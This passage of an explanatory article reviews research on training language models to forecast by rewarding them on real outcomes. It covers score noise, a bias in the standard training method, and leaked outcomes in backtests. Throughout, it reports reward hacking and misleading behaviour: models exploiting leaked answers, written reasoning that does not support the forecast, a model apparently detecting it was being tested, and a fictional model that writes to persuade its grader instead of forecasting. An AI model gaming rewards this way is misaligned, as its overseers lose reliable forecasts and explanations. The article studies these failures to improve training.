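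The final score was slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, but Thinking Machines gives no margins of error for the scores, so it is safer to treat the two models as level. The training questions also run to December 2025, well past the test quarter, so information about the test events may have leaked into training.

When Mantic repeated the training without the research summaries or the tool for mixing scenarios, the model gained only 3 points, compared with 7 in the full setup. Even after training, it scored lower than the untrained model had with the summaries and the tool. In this system, then, the two together improved the score more than training did. Mantic removed both at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

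### How little one outcome reveals

All three runs reward each forecast based on a single outcome, which is a poor guide to whether the forecast was sensible. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One of the model's attempts gives the correct 60%, and another gives 90%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are as follows.

| Forecast | If the event happens (60%) | If it doesn't (40%) | On average |
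|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

On six questions in ten, the overconfident forecast scores 0.15 better, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to it. On the other four it scores 0.45 worse, so over many questions it loses an average of 0.09 per question.

The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.29 across questions. Its average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.29/√n, so it takes about 43 questions for the gap of 0.09 to reach twice its standard error. Smaller errors take far more questions to detect. If p is the true chance and d is the error in the forecast, the number of questions needed is 16p(1 − p)/d², or about 1,500 for a forecast of 65% when the true chance is 60%. The questions also have to be independent. Polymarket's questions about different ranges of tomorrow's temperature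 in London are not, because a single thermometer reading settles all of them.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise hurts training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Some copies of a small model were rewarded for coming close to the true answer. For others, Levy treated the true answer as a percentage chance, tossed a coin with that chance of heads, and rewarded closeness to 100 for heads or 0 for tails. Giving the true answer is the best strategy under both rewards. The copies rewarded on the true answer ended up getting about 75% of problems right. The coin-toss copies averaged about 65% after 512 examples, slightly below the 67.5% of a control that had learned only the answer format. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

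The larger runs also progressed unevenly, even though luck could average out over their thousands of questions. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, an open recipe for this kind of training, gives scores from every sixteenth step of a run with Qwen3.8-27B. Converted to ordinary Brier scores, they fell from 0.200 at the start to 0.174 halfway through, rose to 0.193 at the three-quarters mark, and ended at 0.171. Stopping at three-quarters would have captured only about a quarter of the final improvement. The test questions were the same every time, so the swings came from changes in the model.

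### Agents that do their own research

The same arithmetic helps in judging two papers from October 2026. Both train a model that searches for evidence itself, whereas in the three main runs above, other software had already collected it. The reward can therefore also shape how the model searches.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper describes the model as ahead of every leading model tested but gives no confidence interval for the 0.002 difference.

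A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is no evidence of a difference in skill. Suppose one forecaster always says 55% and another always says 45%, on events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Their scores differ by 0.1 on every question, and chance decides which forecaster does better. Over 265 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.006, three times the reported gap. It would take 10,000 such questions for a gap of 0.002 to reach twice its standard error.

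Both scores are also worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by saying 50% every time, which makes the trained model's win over Opus less impressive. The test was hard because Afifi and colleagues deliberately left out questions on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189 on it. On the 104 most uncertain questions, the trained model scored 0.274 and Opus 0.281.

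The comparison with the same model before training is the better evidence in the paper. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%. The calibration figures cover only submitted forecasts, so the figures before and after training are based on somewhat different questions. With about 26 forecasts in each of the ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an error of up to about 0.08 by chance. Still, Afifi and colleagues found improvements of 30 to 40% in two other versions of the experiment, and a consistent result of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

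Of all the training runs here, the one in *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most convincing statistics. The model forecast each event as of several dates before the outcome, searching only the news available on each date. The training data covered 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. The paper's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. On 230 later events, training lowered the score from 0.731 (95% interval 0.685 to 0.777) to 0.626 (0.574 to 0.677) and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. The intervals account for forecasts about the same event sharing an outcome.

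Part of the benefit came from training on more than one date for each event. When the team used just one, the score was 0.668. The extra dates add no new outcomes, so they can't remove the luck in any single result, but they train the model on the same event with different amounts of evidence.

Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's training method to their starting model. The trained model scored slightly worse than the untrained one on the 230 events (0.765 compared with 0.731, where lower is better) and slightly better on a second set of questions (0.583 compared with 0.612). They think the method did poorly because it trains on evidence that someone else has already collected. The trained model made 8.3 calls to its search and reading tools per forecast instead of 12.4. The intervals overlap in both tests, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their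 own, so this is only weak evidence that a method may not carry over from one forecasting setup to another.

### Why several teams changed the standard method

The most common training method in these papers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. The original version divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This helps keep training stable, but it undermines the Brier score.

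Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 90% in another. Both are off by 10 points, so training should favour neither. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.08 better. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 0.32 worse, but that happens only a quarter as often, so the two effects cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance, because with two attempts the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The 90% forecast gets the +1 four times in five, so training pushes the model towards it.

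Ye and colleagues work out that, for large groups, training pushes forecasts towards a distorted probability. This is the true chance of each outcome divided by the spread of the scores under that outcome, then rescaled so that the total is 1. If a model's forecasts cluster around the correct 80%, its scores vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The distorted odds are therefore 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and training pushes the model towards 94%. Once it gets there, the target moves further still. With more than two possible answers, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

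Turtel and colleagues found that under standard GRPO, without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model reasoned that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts dropped to 7.9%, but the model sometimes drifted into gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence. They added the penalties for bad text to address this.

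A controlled test by Ye and colleagues supports this. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the division, using two proper scoring rules. Under both rules, the division made the probabilities steadily worse but left the share of correct top answers about the same, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The teams behind OpenForecaster and Mantic's model also dropped the division. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* adds, as a further reason, that training is more stable without it when all the attempts at a question earn nearly the same reward. Levy kept the division but regrets it in a note later added to the thesis, because it weakens the results on training from outcomes. The models that answered 50% to everything may have failed partly because of the division. In general, a proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the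 best strategy only if the training program uses the scores unchanged.

### When rewarding the outcome failed

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state, during National Football League (NFL) games, the probability that the team with the ball would win. When they rewarded the model based on who won, its calibration got worse. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and because training on the final probability corrupted the written reasoning that came before it.

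They addressed each problem separately. They replaced the actual result with a past win rate, the share of teams in similar situations that went on to win. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer without reasoning first or let training adjust only the final number, not the text before it. The model that answered without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

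It is unclear why training on outcomes failed here and worked elsewhere. Every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays may provide only a few dozen independent outcomes. The task may also have required more precise estimates. Many language models start out overconfident on many kinds of questions, and a noisy reward can correct that large, general error long before it can teach a model to distinguish a 62% chance of winning from a 66% chance.

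The remedy removes the luck, but it can make a model's reports less honest in cases like the county's bridges. A model rewarded for matching a past average does best to report that average, whatever else it knows. Suppose 20% of bridges of a certain age and design have turned out to have cracked bearings, and vibration data make the model 95% confident that Bridge 12 is one of them. The model does best to report 20% if the county rewards it for matching the rate among similar bridges, but 95% if the county waits and bases the reward on what the crew finds.

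The loss was small in football because few facts matter much beyond the score, the clock and the position of the ball. Singh and colleagues found that a simple statistical table had the same Brier score as their trained model, and they attribute the market's small lead over both to live information that neither had. That explanation doesn't apply to a system that people want to question because it has information they lack.

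The same objection applies to training on market prices, which also avoids the noise in outcomes. Levy's most successful models learned from current Polymarket prices on 512 heavily traded questions. Training took only hours on a single graphics processor, and the models came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a price reflects what people currently believe, so training on it doesn't reward a model for reporting that the crowd is wrong, even when the model has good evidence. Outcomes are noisy, but they are the only one of these three targets that can reward a model for knowing more than its overseers.

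### Which part of the answer gets graded

OpenForecaster answered each question with a name or short phrase and a confidence. To test what happens when the reward depends on only one of these, its developers trained the same model with three rewards and compared the results on 207 validation questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | Lower than with the combined reward | Worse than useless |
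| Brier-style reward alone | Improved, but less than with the combined reward | Good |
| Both added together | Best | As good as with the Brier-style reward alone |

"Worse than useless" is meant literally. On the Brier-style scale, where higher is better, a model that always states a confidence of 0% scores 0, and the model trained for accuracy alone scored below that. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure would average −0.12. The reward never depended on the stated confidence, so training did nothing to keep it accurate.

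This is a small example of a larger worry about delayed verification. The model made two statements in the same answer, but only one was graded against the facts during training, and the other, a confidence figure, stayed unreliable. Training the first to be accurate was evidently not enough to make the second reliable. It doesn't follow that a model will be dishonest about whole questions that nobody checks, since a confidence figure is an unusual kind of statement and the model may never have learned to produce a good one.

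The Brier-style reward on its own led the model to answer "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, in about 40% of cases. Adding the extra point for right answers cut that to about 4%. The model gave up so often because the Brier-style reward for long shots is small, as the proofs predict. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with an honest confidence of 10% earns an average of 0.01, while "Unknown" earns 0. That difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

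A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence hides its best guess, even though the answer sounds modest and is in a sense truthful. A stated 10% suspicion about one bridge is much more useful than a refusal to name any to an overseer deciding which of the county's bridges to look at first. The extra point encourages the model to state these guesses.

### Better probabilities without a test for lying

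Together, the experiments give good reason to think that training a model with rewards based on outcomes can make its probabilities more accurate and better calibrated. The gains over the same model before this training are larger and more consistent than the widely quoted gains over rival models.

Ye and colleagues tested where the gain came from. They saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had each found, then had several models forecast from these fixed sets without searching. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. The larger gain came from how the trained model used the articles. Given the same set, it scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model.

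More than half of that second gain remained when the models got only the question and no articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as an even spread. It seems to have learned, among other things, not to express confidence when it had almost no information.

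An overseer would welcome that change, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model became more honest. The untrained model may have had no settled view and stated high probabilities out of habit, in which case its forecasts now match its beliefs better and it has become more honest. Or it may really have been overconfident, and training corrected its judgment. Then it was already honest and has only become a better forecaster. The Brier score improves by the same amount in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need a measure of the model's beliefs separate from the graded forecast, and none of these experiments had one.

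None of these experiments tested for lying either. In a backtest, the model doesn't know the outcome, so it has little to lie about, and the reward gave these models no reason to mislead anyone about their forecasts. The closest evidence is in their written reasoning. The Polymarket model admitted it might be missing something, then answered with complete certainty, which its reasoning didn't support. In the NFL experiment, ordinary training damaged the reasoning so much that the forecast no longer followed from it. Neither case necessarily involved an intent to deceive, but in both, a reader who relied on the model's explanation would have misunderstood how it reached its forecast.

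## Audits of leaked outcomes

By the time researchers run a backtest, the outcomes are already in news archives, search engines and sometimes the model's own weights. Outcome leakage occurs when the answer, or a hint of it, reaches the model before it makes its forecast. Leakage inflates test scores, and in training it also changes what the model learns to do.

A proper scoring rule does not protect against leaked outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward favours the best probability that the evidence available on the forecast date can support, but they assume that the model has no other information about the outcome. If the model also finds a hint, the best report is the probability given both the evidence and the hint. A model that reports this probability is still sincere, but training now rewards it for finding hints as well as for weighing evidence.

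In the bridge example, suppose a clerk writes the questions after the crews have finished. If a crew found a crack, the clerk asks, "Are the bearings on the east pier of Bridge 12 cracked?" If not, the clerk asks, "Are the bearings on Bridge 31 cracked?" A system can score well by answering yes whenever the question names a pier, without looking at the vibration data. No crew will open the 40 bridges due for demolition, so an engineer who names a pier when asking about one of them is going on a hunch. The system would then report a crack because the engineer suspects one. It would behave like an evaluation simulator, even though every reward in its training came from a true finding.

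### Hints in the question

This kind of leak is common when language models write the questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that over 40% of the questions that survived its first round of checks, more than 60,000 in all, contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade this. A second model fixed about 90% of these cases by rewriting the phrases that gave the answer away, and an exact search for the answer caught the rest.

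The researchers also tested how much harm these leaks do in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 questions as first written and, with identical settings, on 30,000 questions after removing the leaks. Training on the original questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on the cleaned questions made it better. They suggest that the first model learned shortcuts, which is plausible because finding the answer in the question is rewarded in training but doesn't help on a clean test. The experiment is the most direct evidence that leakage damages what a model learns, though it doesn't show what the first model learned instead.

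An exact search for the answer misses indirect clues. For example, if a question about the next prime minister of Ukraine includes the phrase "when she takes office", the pronoun rules out every male candidate.

The choice of event can also hint at the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset that other researchers generated from news reports. The question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and anyone asked would have put the chance near zero. A model that has learned that such questions come from news reports scores best by answering yes with near certainty. Some teams add altered copies that resolve the other way, but these are often just as oddly specific.

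To see how well a model could do using shortcuts alone, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from this dataset and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions, it still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction site, it scored only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

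The fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer, even if people wrote the question in good faith. Suppose researchers running a backtest in 2025 use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have resolved by 2025 only if the answer is no. Similarly, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be in a set of questions that resolved by January 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset that Halawi and colleagues used revealed their answers this way, as did at least 10% in another dataset. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

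Missing questions are harder to fix. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a program that turns news into questions will rarely produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A model trained on the resulting questions could learn that companies it is asked about stay in business.

### Hints in the evidence

Most forecasting systems read news before they answer, and search engines are bad at excluding information published after a given date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites update pages without changing the date, and add sidebars and comments to old pages.

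Search rankings can also leak later information, even if nobody has edited the old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 ranked results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology highly, though the institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" before 2022 returned articles on conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date. These examples only suggest a leak, because nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine for comparison.

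OpenForecaster takes its articles from monthly snapshots of a public news archive instead of live search, so later edits can't reach the model. It uses only articles from at least a month before the question resolves. The ranking step could still leak outcomes, because the system selects excerpts with a recent Qwen3 model that may have learned associations from later text. Paleka and colleagues recommend older models or simple word matching for this step, although these give worse search results.

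The one-month gap mainly helps against late reporting, but it fails when the answer was public more than a month before the question resolves. Suppose a laboratory announces a discovery in March, a newspaper covers it in June, and a program uses the newspaper article to write a question that resolves at the end of June. An April article that mentions the discovery would be old enough to be allowed, but it would reveal the answer. For its test questions, the OpenForecaster team therefore had another model search the web for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and kept only the 64% of questions that resolved after the start of May.

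Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web during training, so they needed filters that work on live results. A blocklist excludes prediction markets and known copies of them. A date filter then drops pages from after the forecast date and deletes lines that mention later facts. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, screens each remaining result. On a set of labelled examples, Haiku made no mistakes, while four other models threw away too much valid evidence.

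One of their published transcripts shows how a strict filter can deprive a model of useful evidence. The model was asked to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The filter rejected both pages that the model tried to open in its first four turns, including a Wikipedia article about the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. The model was left with old search results and discussed what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It forecast 20% and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was an excellent 0.04. Training would reward this forecast even though its evidence was about two years out of date.

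The transcript also suggests that the model had detected it was in a backtest, because its reasoning included a reminder to avoid "outcome words" in its searches. Detecting this made the reasoning about Queen Elizabeth's age possible. The filter may even create a new hint, because the model gets a message whenever a page is rejected, and events that happened probably leave more pages to reject than events that didn't. With enough training, a model could learn to predict outcomes from the number of rejections.

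Blocking prediction markets matters because a model can score well by copying their prices. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the current price, all of the models moved close to the crowd's forecast, with Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215 compared with 0.189 for the crowd. Hiding the price made the scores worse by 0.04 to 0.075, which is several times the effect of any training the researchers measured. A model that relies on a price from before the forecast date is repeating other people's beliefs, though such a price doesn't leak the outcome. A later price may leak it almost completely.

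### When a model's knowledge ends

Even if neither the question nor the evidence reveals the outcome, the model may have learned it during training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage, because the outcome is in the model's parameters. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff as a guide for users, but it may not account for data they added after the main phase of training.

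An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in the prompt to November 2023, it correctly dated Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Stated cutoffs can also be too late. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the public training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents from the US Federal Reserve. The latest one they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

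The safest upper bound on a model's training cutoff is the day its weights were released, since its training data can't include anything later. Ye et al. and Afifi et al. both trained only on events after their starting model's release. OpenForecaster's training questions don't meet this standard. They cover January 2024 to April 2025, and its starting model, Qwen3, was released in April 2025 with no official cutoff. When asked, Qwen3 usually gives a cutoff of October 2023 or June 2024, so its original training data may include some of the events it was later trained to forecast. The test questions avoid this problem because they come from after the release.

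### Measuring what memory is worth

The usual check for parametric leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, with a gap of up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse with time even without leakage.

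They also prove that scores alone can't measure the leak, however many questions there are. If a model averages 0.15 on events before its cutoff (lower is better), its score without the leak could be anywhere from 0.15, which would mean nothing leaked, to 1. To narrow that range, researchers need an outside reference, such as a comparable model that can't have seen the outcomes.

A vague memory is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model would honestly forecast 30% for an event that did happen, which gives a Brier score of 0.49. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12, a quarter of what it was. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w and the score by (1 − w)². The share of the honest score that disappears is

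1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

With w = 0.3 the model already gets 51% of the benefit of complete memorization.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (words and pieces of words), including news-style documents about the topics of 988 forecasting questions. They stated the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's. They randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 documents. The copy that had read the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no documents. Its advantage was about 0.01 with one document, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. With sixty-four documents, the advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest, so leakage inflates a model's measured skill most on the questions it is worst at. The Polymarket model in the previous section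 improved by 0.025 through training. The question sets differ, and Zhang and Stadie chose questions on which their model was uncertain, but a handful of leaked documents can plausibly affect a score as much as a training run does.

Then they looked for leaks in commercial models. A sudden drop in performance at a model's cutoff suggests leakage, because memorized outcomes stop abruptly there, while honest knowledge should fade gradually afterward. Four leading models showed no significant drop at their cutoffs. But when they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time, they found a drop of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its stated cutoff of December 2025.

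The GPT-5.5 result is tentative because it rests on only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. The same kind of estimate was too high in the planted experiment, at 0.052 when the true average benefit was 0.024. Most of the planted documents reported that something had not happened, so the model also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them, which made the drop look bigger.

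The results that showed no leak are weak evidence too. The tests that compared models at their cutoffs could reliably detect a leak only if it was at least 0.05 to 0.11, which is at least twice the Polymarket model's gain from training. A team that finds no leak this way can't rule out one large enough to explain its model's improvement.

Comparing a model with itself before training removes part of this worry, because both versions start with the same memories. But training could teach the model to rely on them more. If w rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of the honest score that memory removes rises from 19% to 51%, which would look just like better forecasting. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this, since they didn't train their copies with reinforcement learning. This possibility is a reason to prefer training on events from after the model's release, even when the test is clean.

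Arunkumar and colleagues measured memory more directly by giving models only a date, such as a quarter of 2021, and asking whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2% in that quarter. For comparison, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year, each trained only on text from before that year ended. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a quarter with strong growth than to one without, so guessing would get 0.5.

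Random guessing turned out to be the wrong baseline for detecting leaked outcomes, because a model can beat it without having seen them. A version of ChronoGPT whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. On a similar question, whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, models from another family with dated training cutoffs scored 0.79 without any knowledge of the outcomes. The date alone helps a model answer, because growth and interest rates stay high or low for years at a time.

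Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the growth question. ChronoGPT scored 0.48 when each quarter was given to a version whose training text ended before the outcome, and six of the seven models beat it by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. The modern models have therefore probably memorized which years were good. Size may also explain part of the gap, because their lead over the newest ChronoGPT, whose training text covered every outcome, was not significant after the same correction.

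Arunkumar and colleagues then checked whether memory improved forecasts. They had each model read Federal Reserve documents and used its readings to forecast economic growth. Models whose training data could have included the outcome had forecast errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than those of ChronoGPT versions whose training data couldn't have included it. The test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13%, and leaving out 2020 or 2021 changed the sign of some results. The study therefore found memory but couldn't determine whether it improved the forecasts. It covers a single central bank and about 50 quarters of forecasts, and a backtest with thousands of varied questions would have a better chance of finding an effect.

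### Training on events later than the test

A training run can also create a leak of its own, if it includes events that happened after the test questions.

| Run | Starting model | Training events | Test events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster 8B | No official cutoff, released April 2025 | January 2024 to April 2025 | May to August 2025 |
| Mantic's model | Stated cutoff before August 2024 | August 2024 to December 2025 | April to June 2025 |
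| ALPHABET | Released July 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |

Mantic's training data extend six months past its test period. Suppose a test question asks in April 2025 whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of June, and a training question from November asks whether one of them will withdraw from it. The test question counts as "unseen" because the two questions differ, but training on the November question gives a model strong evidence about the answer to the April one.

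Thinking Machines' post on the run doesn't address this. It notes that the starting model's cutoff comes before the training questions, which protects the training from leaked outcomes. It also says the comparison includes only models whose cutoff comes before the start of the test tournament. The starting model meets that condition, but the trained model arguably doesn't, because it was trained on outcomes up to December 2025.

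The size of the effect is unknown but may be modest. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and doesn't train the model to reproduce the research summaries it reads, so it probably teaches the model fewer facts than ordinary training on the same text would. When Mantic trained the model without summaries or special tools, it gained 3 points instead of 7. Remembered outcomes should help a model without research at least as much as one with it, so they are unlikely to explain most of the 7 points, unless the model learned the later facts from the summaries. Mantic could find out by retraining the model on questions that resolved before April 2025 and seeing how much of the gain remains.

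Afifi and colleagues were more careful, since all their test questions resolved after all their training questions. But the forecast date can be up to 90 days before a question resolves. A test question that resolves in late May may therefore have a forecast date in early March, and a training question may have resolved in April, after that forecast date. To prevent this overlap completely, every training question has to resolve before the earliest forecast date in the test.

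### Learning outcomes instead of judgment

Outcomes can also leak within the training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains first on who won an election and then on who won the primaries. The model can work out the second answer from the first, so the reward no longer depends on forecasting. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened just before each question and gets little practice at forecasting further ahead.

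The OpenForecaster team tried training on questions in chronological and shuffled order and found no notable difference. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that relied heavily on later outcomes should have learned less from shuffled questions. But the team made its design decisions on a validation set of 207 questions, where the margin of error on a single accuracy figure can be almost 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing more recent facts and how much from better judgment, because the model has seen the same outcomes by the end of training in either order.

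Knowing recent facts can improve a model's forecasts a lot. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, the copy that had read documents with the outcomes removed improved on the original model by 0.036 on questions about those topics, because it had caught up on the news. A forecaster trained on events up to April and tested on events in May has a similar advantage over its untrained version. This advantage is legitimate and users would welcome it, but it goes out of date and is a poor measure of whether the model has become better at weighing evidence or stating its confidence.

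Training on each question only once, as Turtel and colleagues did, limits the problem. Giving recent news to both the trained and the untrained model also helps, because the untrained model can then get recent facts from the news. A stricter control would be to train a third copy on the same questions and news without rewarding it for the outcomes, much as Zhang and Stadie did with their second copy. If the trained model still did better than that copy, recent facts could not be the reason.

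### What a backtest can establish

A backtest can show that training improved a model's forecasts of events it didn't know about if the training events happened after the model's release, the evidence is archived, and the test period begins after training ends. Such a backtest can cover thousands of questions within days, and researchers can repeat it with a different reward or different data. Many remaining flaws matter less when researchers compare two versions of one model, because the flaws affect both versions, as long as training hasn't taught one of them to exploit the flaws.

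Even when no outcomes have leaked, researchers who backtest many models and keep the best scorer can end up with an overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that decides whether a long series of other coins all land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know which, says 50% for every toss and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 (higher is better). A forecaster who always says two-thirds gets −0.64 if the guess about the hidden coin was right and −0.87 if it was wrong. That is worse on average, but with enough tosses this forecaster beats the honest one about half the time. A single election can similarly affect hundreds of political questions, so choosing the best model from one period favours models that gamble confidently. Testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, reduces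 this risk.

Researchers also can't show that a backtest is free of leaks, because they can check only for leaks they have thought of, and the available tests miss small ones. A live question has no outcome yet, so nobody can have edited the outcome into an old article or used it to choose the question, and no model can have memorized it. A live forecaster can still copy a market price.

The supply of clean backtest questions is also shrinking, because developers train on text from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner. This makes live tests more important. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that AI systems forecast as well as the best people rest on backtests, and large live tests have not reliably reproduced those results.

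## Waiting for real outcomes, and ways to shorten the wait

Questions about future events avoid leaked outcomes, but nobody can grade the answers until the outcomes are known. Suppose developers ask a model on 7 August who will win a presidential election on 7 November. The reward arrives three months later, and by then the developers may have retrained the model many times or stopped using it.

### What a three-month wait does to training

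Reinforcement learning works best when the answers come from the same model that is being trained. In November the developers have only the August model's answers, and the current model may no longer reason that way. They can compensate by weighting each old answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the August model, but these weights can become extreme for long answers. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that answer has far more influence on training than the others. Training programs usually limit the weights, which keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact.

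Waiting for each batch of results before asking the next questions also limits developers to four rounds a year if the forecasts take three months to resolve. The model in *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, went through 160 updates, which would take 40 years at that pace. Developers could ask new questions every day, so that results arrive daily after the first three months, but each result would score an answer from the model as it was three months earlier. If the model started to overrate incumbents in August, no reward would penalize this until November.

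Developers may therefore grade long-range forecasts immediately, by how convincing they look. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Arun, describes a possible result through a fictional model called Requiem. Its one-week forecasts are superb, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best humans. During training, developers checked its forecasts against events only if the events resolved within about a month, and a second model graded the rest immediately. In August, Requiem is asked about the November election and gives an answer more polished than its short-range forecasts. By October, events no longer match that answer, even on points that Requiem's record suggests it should have predicted correctly.

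Requiem could have made a good three-month forecast, but its training never rewarded it for trying. It behaves like an evaluation simulator, forecasting events when it will be graded on what happens and writing persuasively when another model will grade it. Developers could instead leave long-range questions out of training, but then they would have to hope that good habits learned on short-range questions carry over.

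### Asking about tomorrow

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to ask about events that will happen soon. Han and colleagues' live training system, FutureWorld, runs on a daily cycle.

Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses fixed templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence. About 2,000 usually remain, and the program picks 500 spread across subjects.

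At 20:00 the model makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt, it has to search the web at least once and finish with a probability. The program stores each attempt in full, including the searches and their results. At 20:30 the next day it looks up the outcomes, adds a reward to each stored attempt and updates the model. The reward is the negative of the Brier score. If the model gave no valid probability, the reward is −1, the worst possible. The update ignores the text that came back from searches, since the model didn't write it.

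On this timetable, the model answers Tuesday's questions half an hour before it is trained on Monday's results. When the rewards for Tuesday's answers arrive on Wednesday evening, the model has changed once since giving those answers, which is a small mismatch compared with three months of changes.

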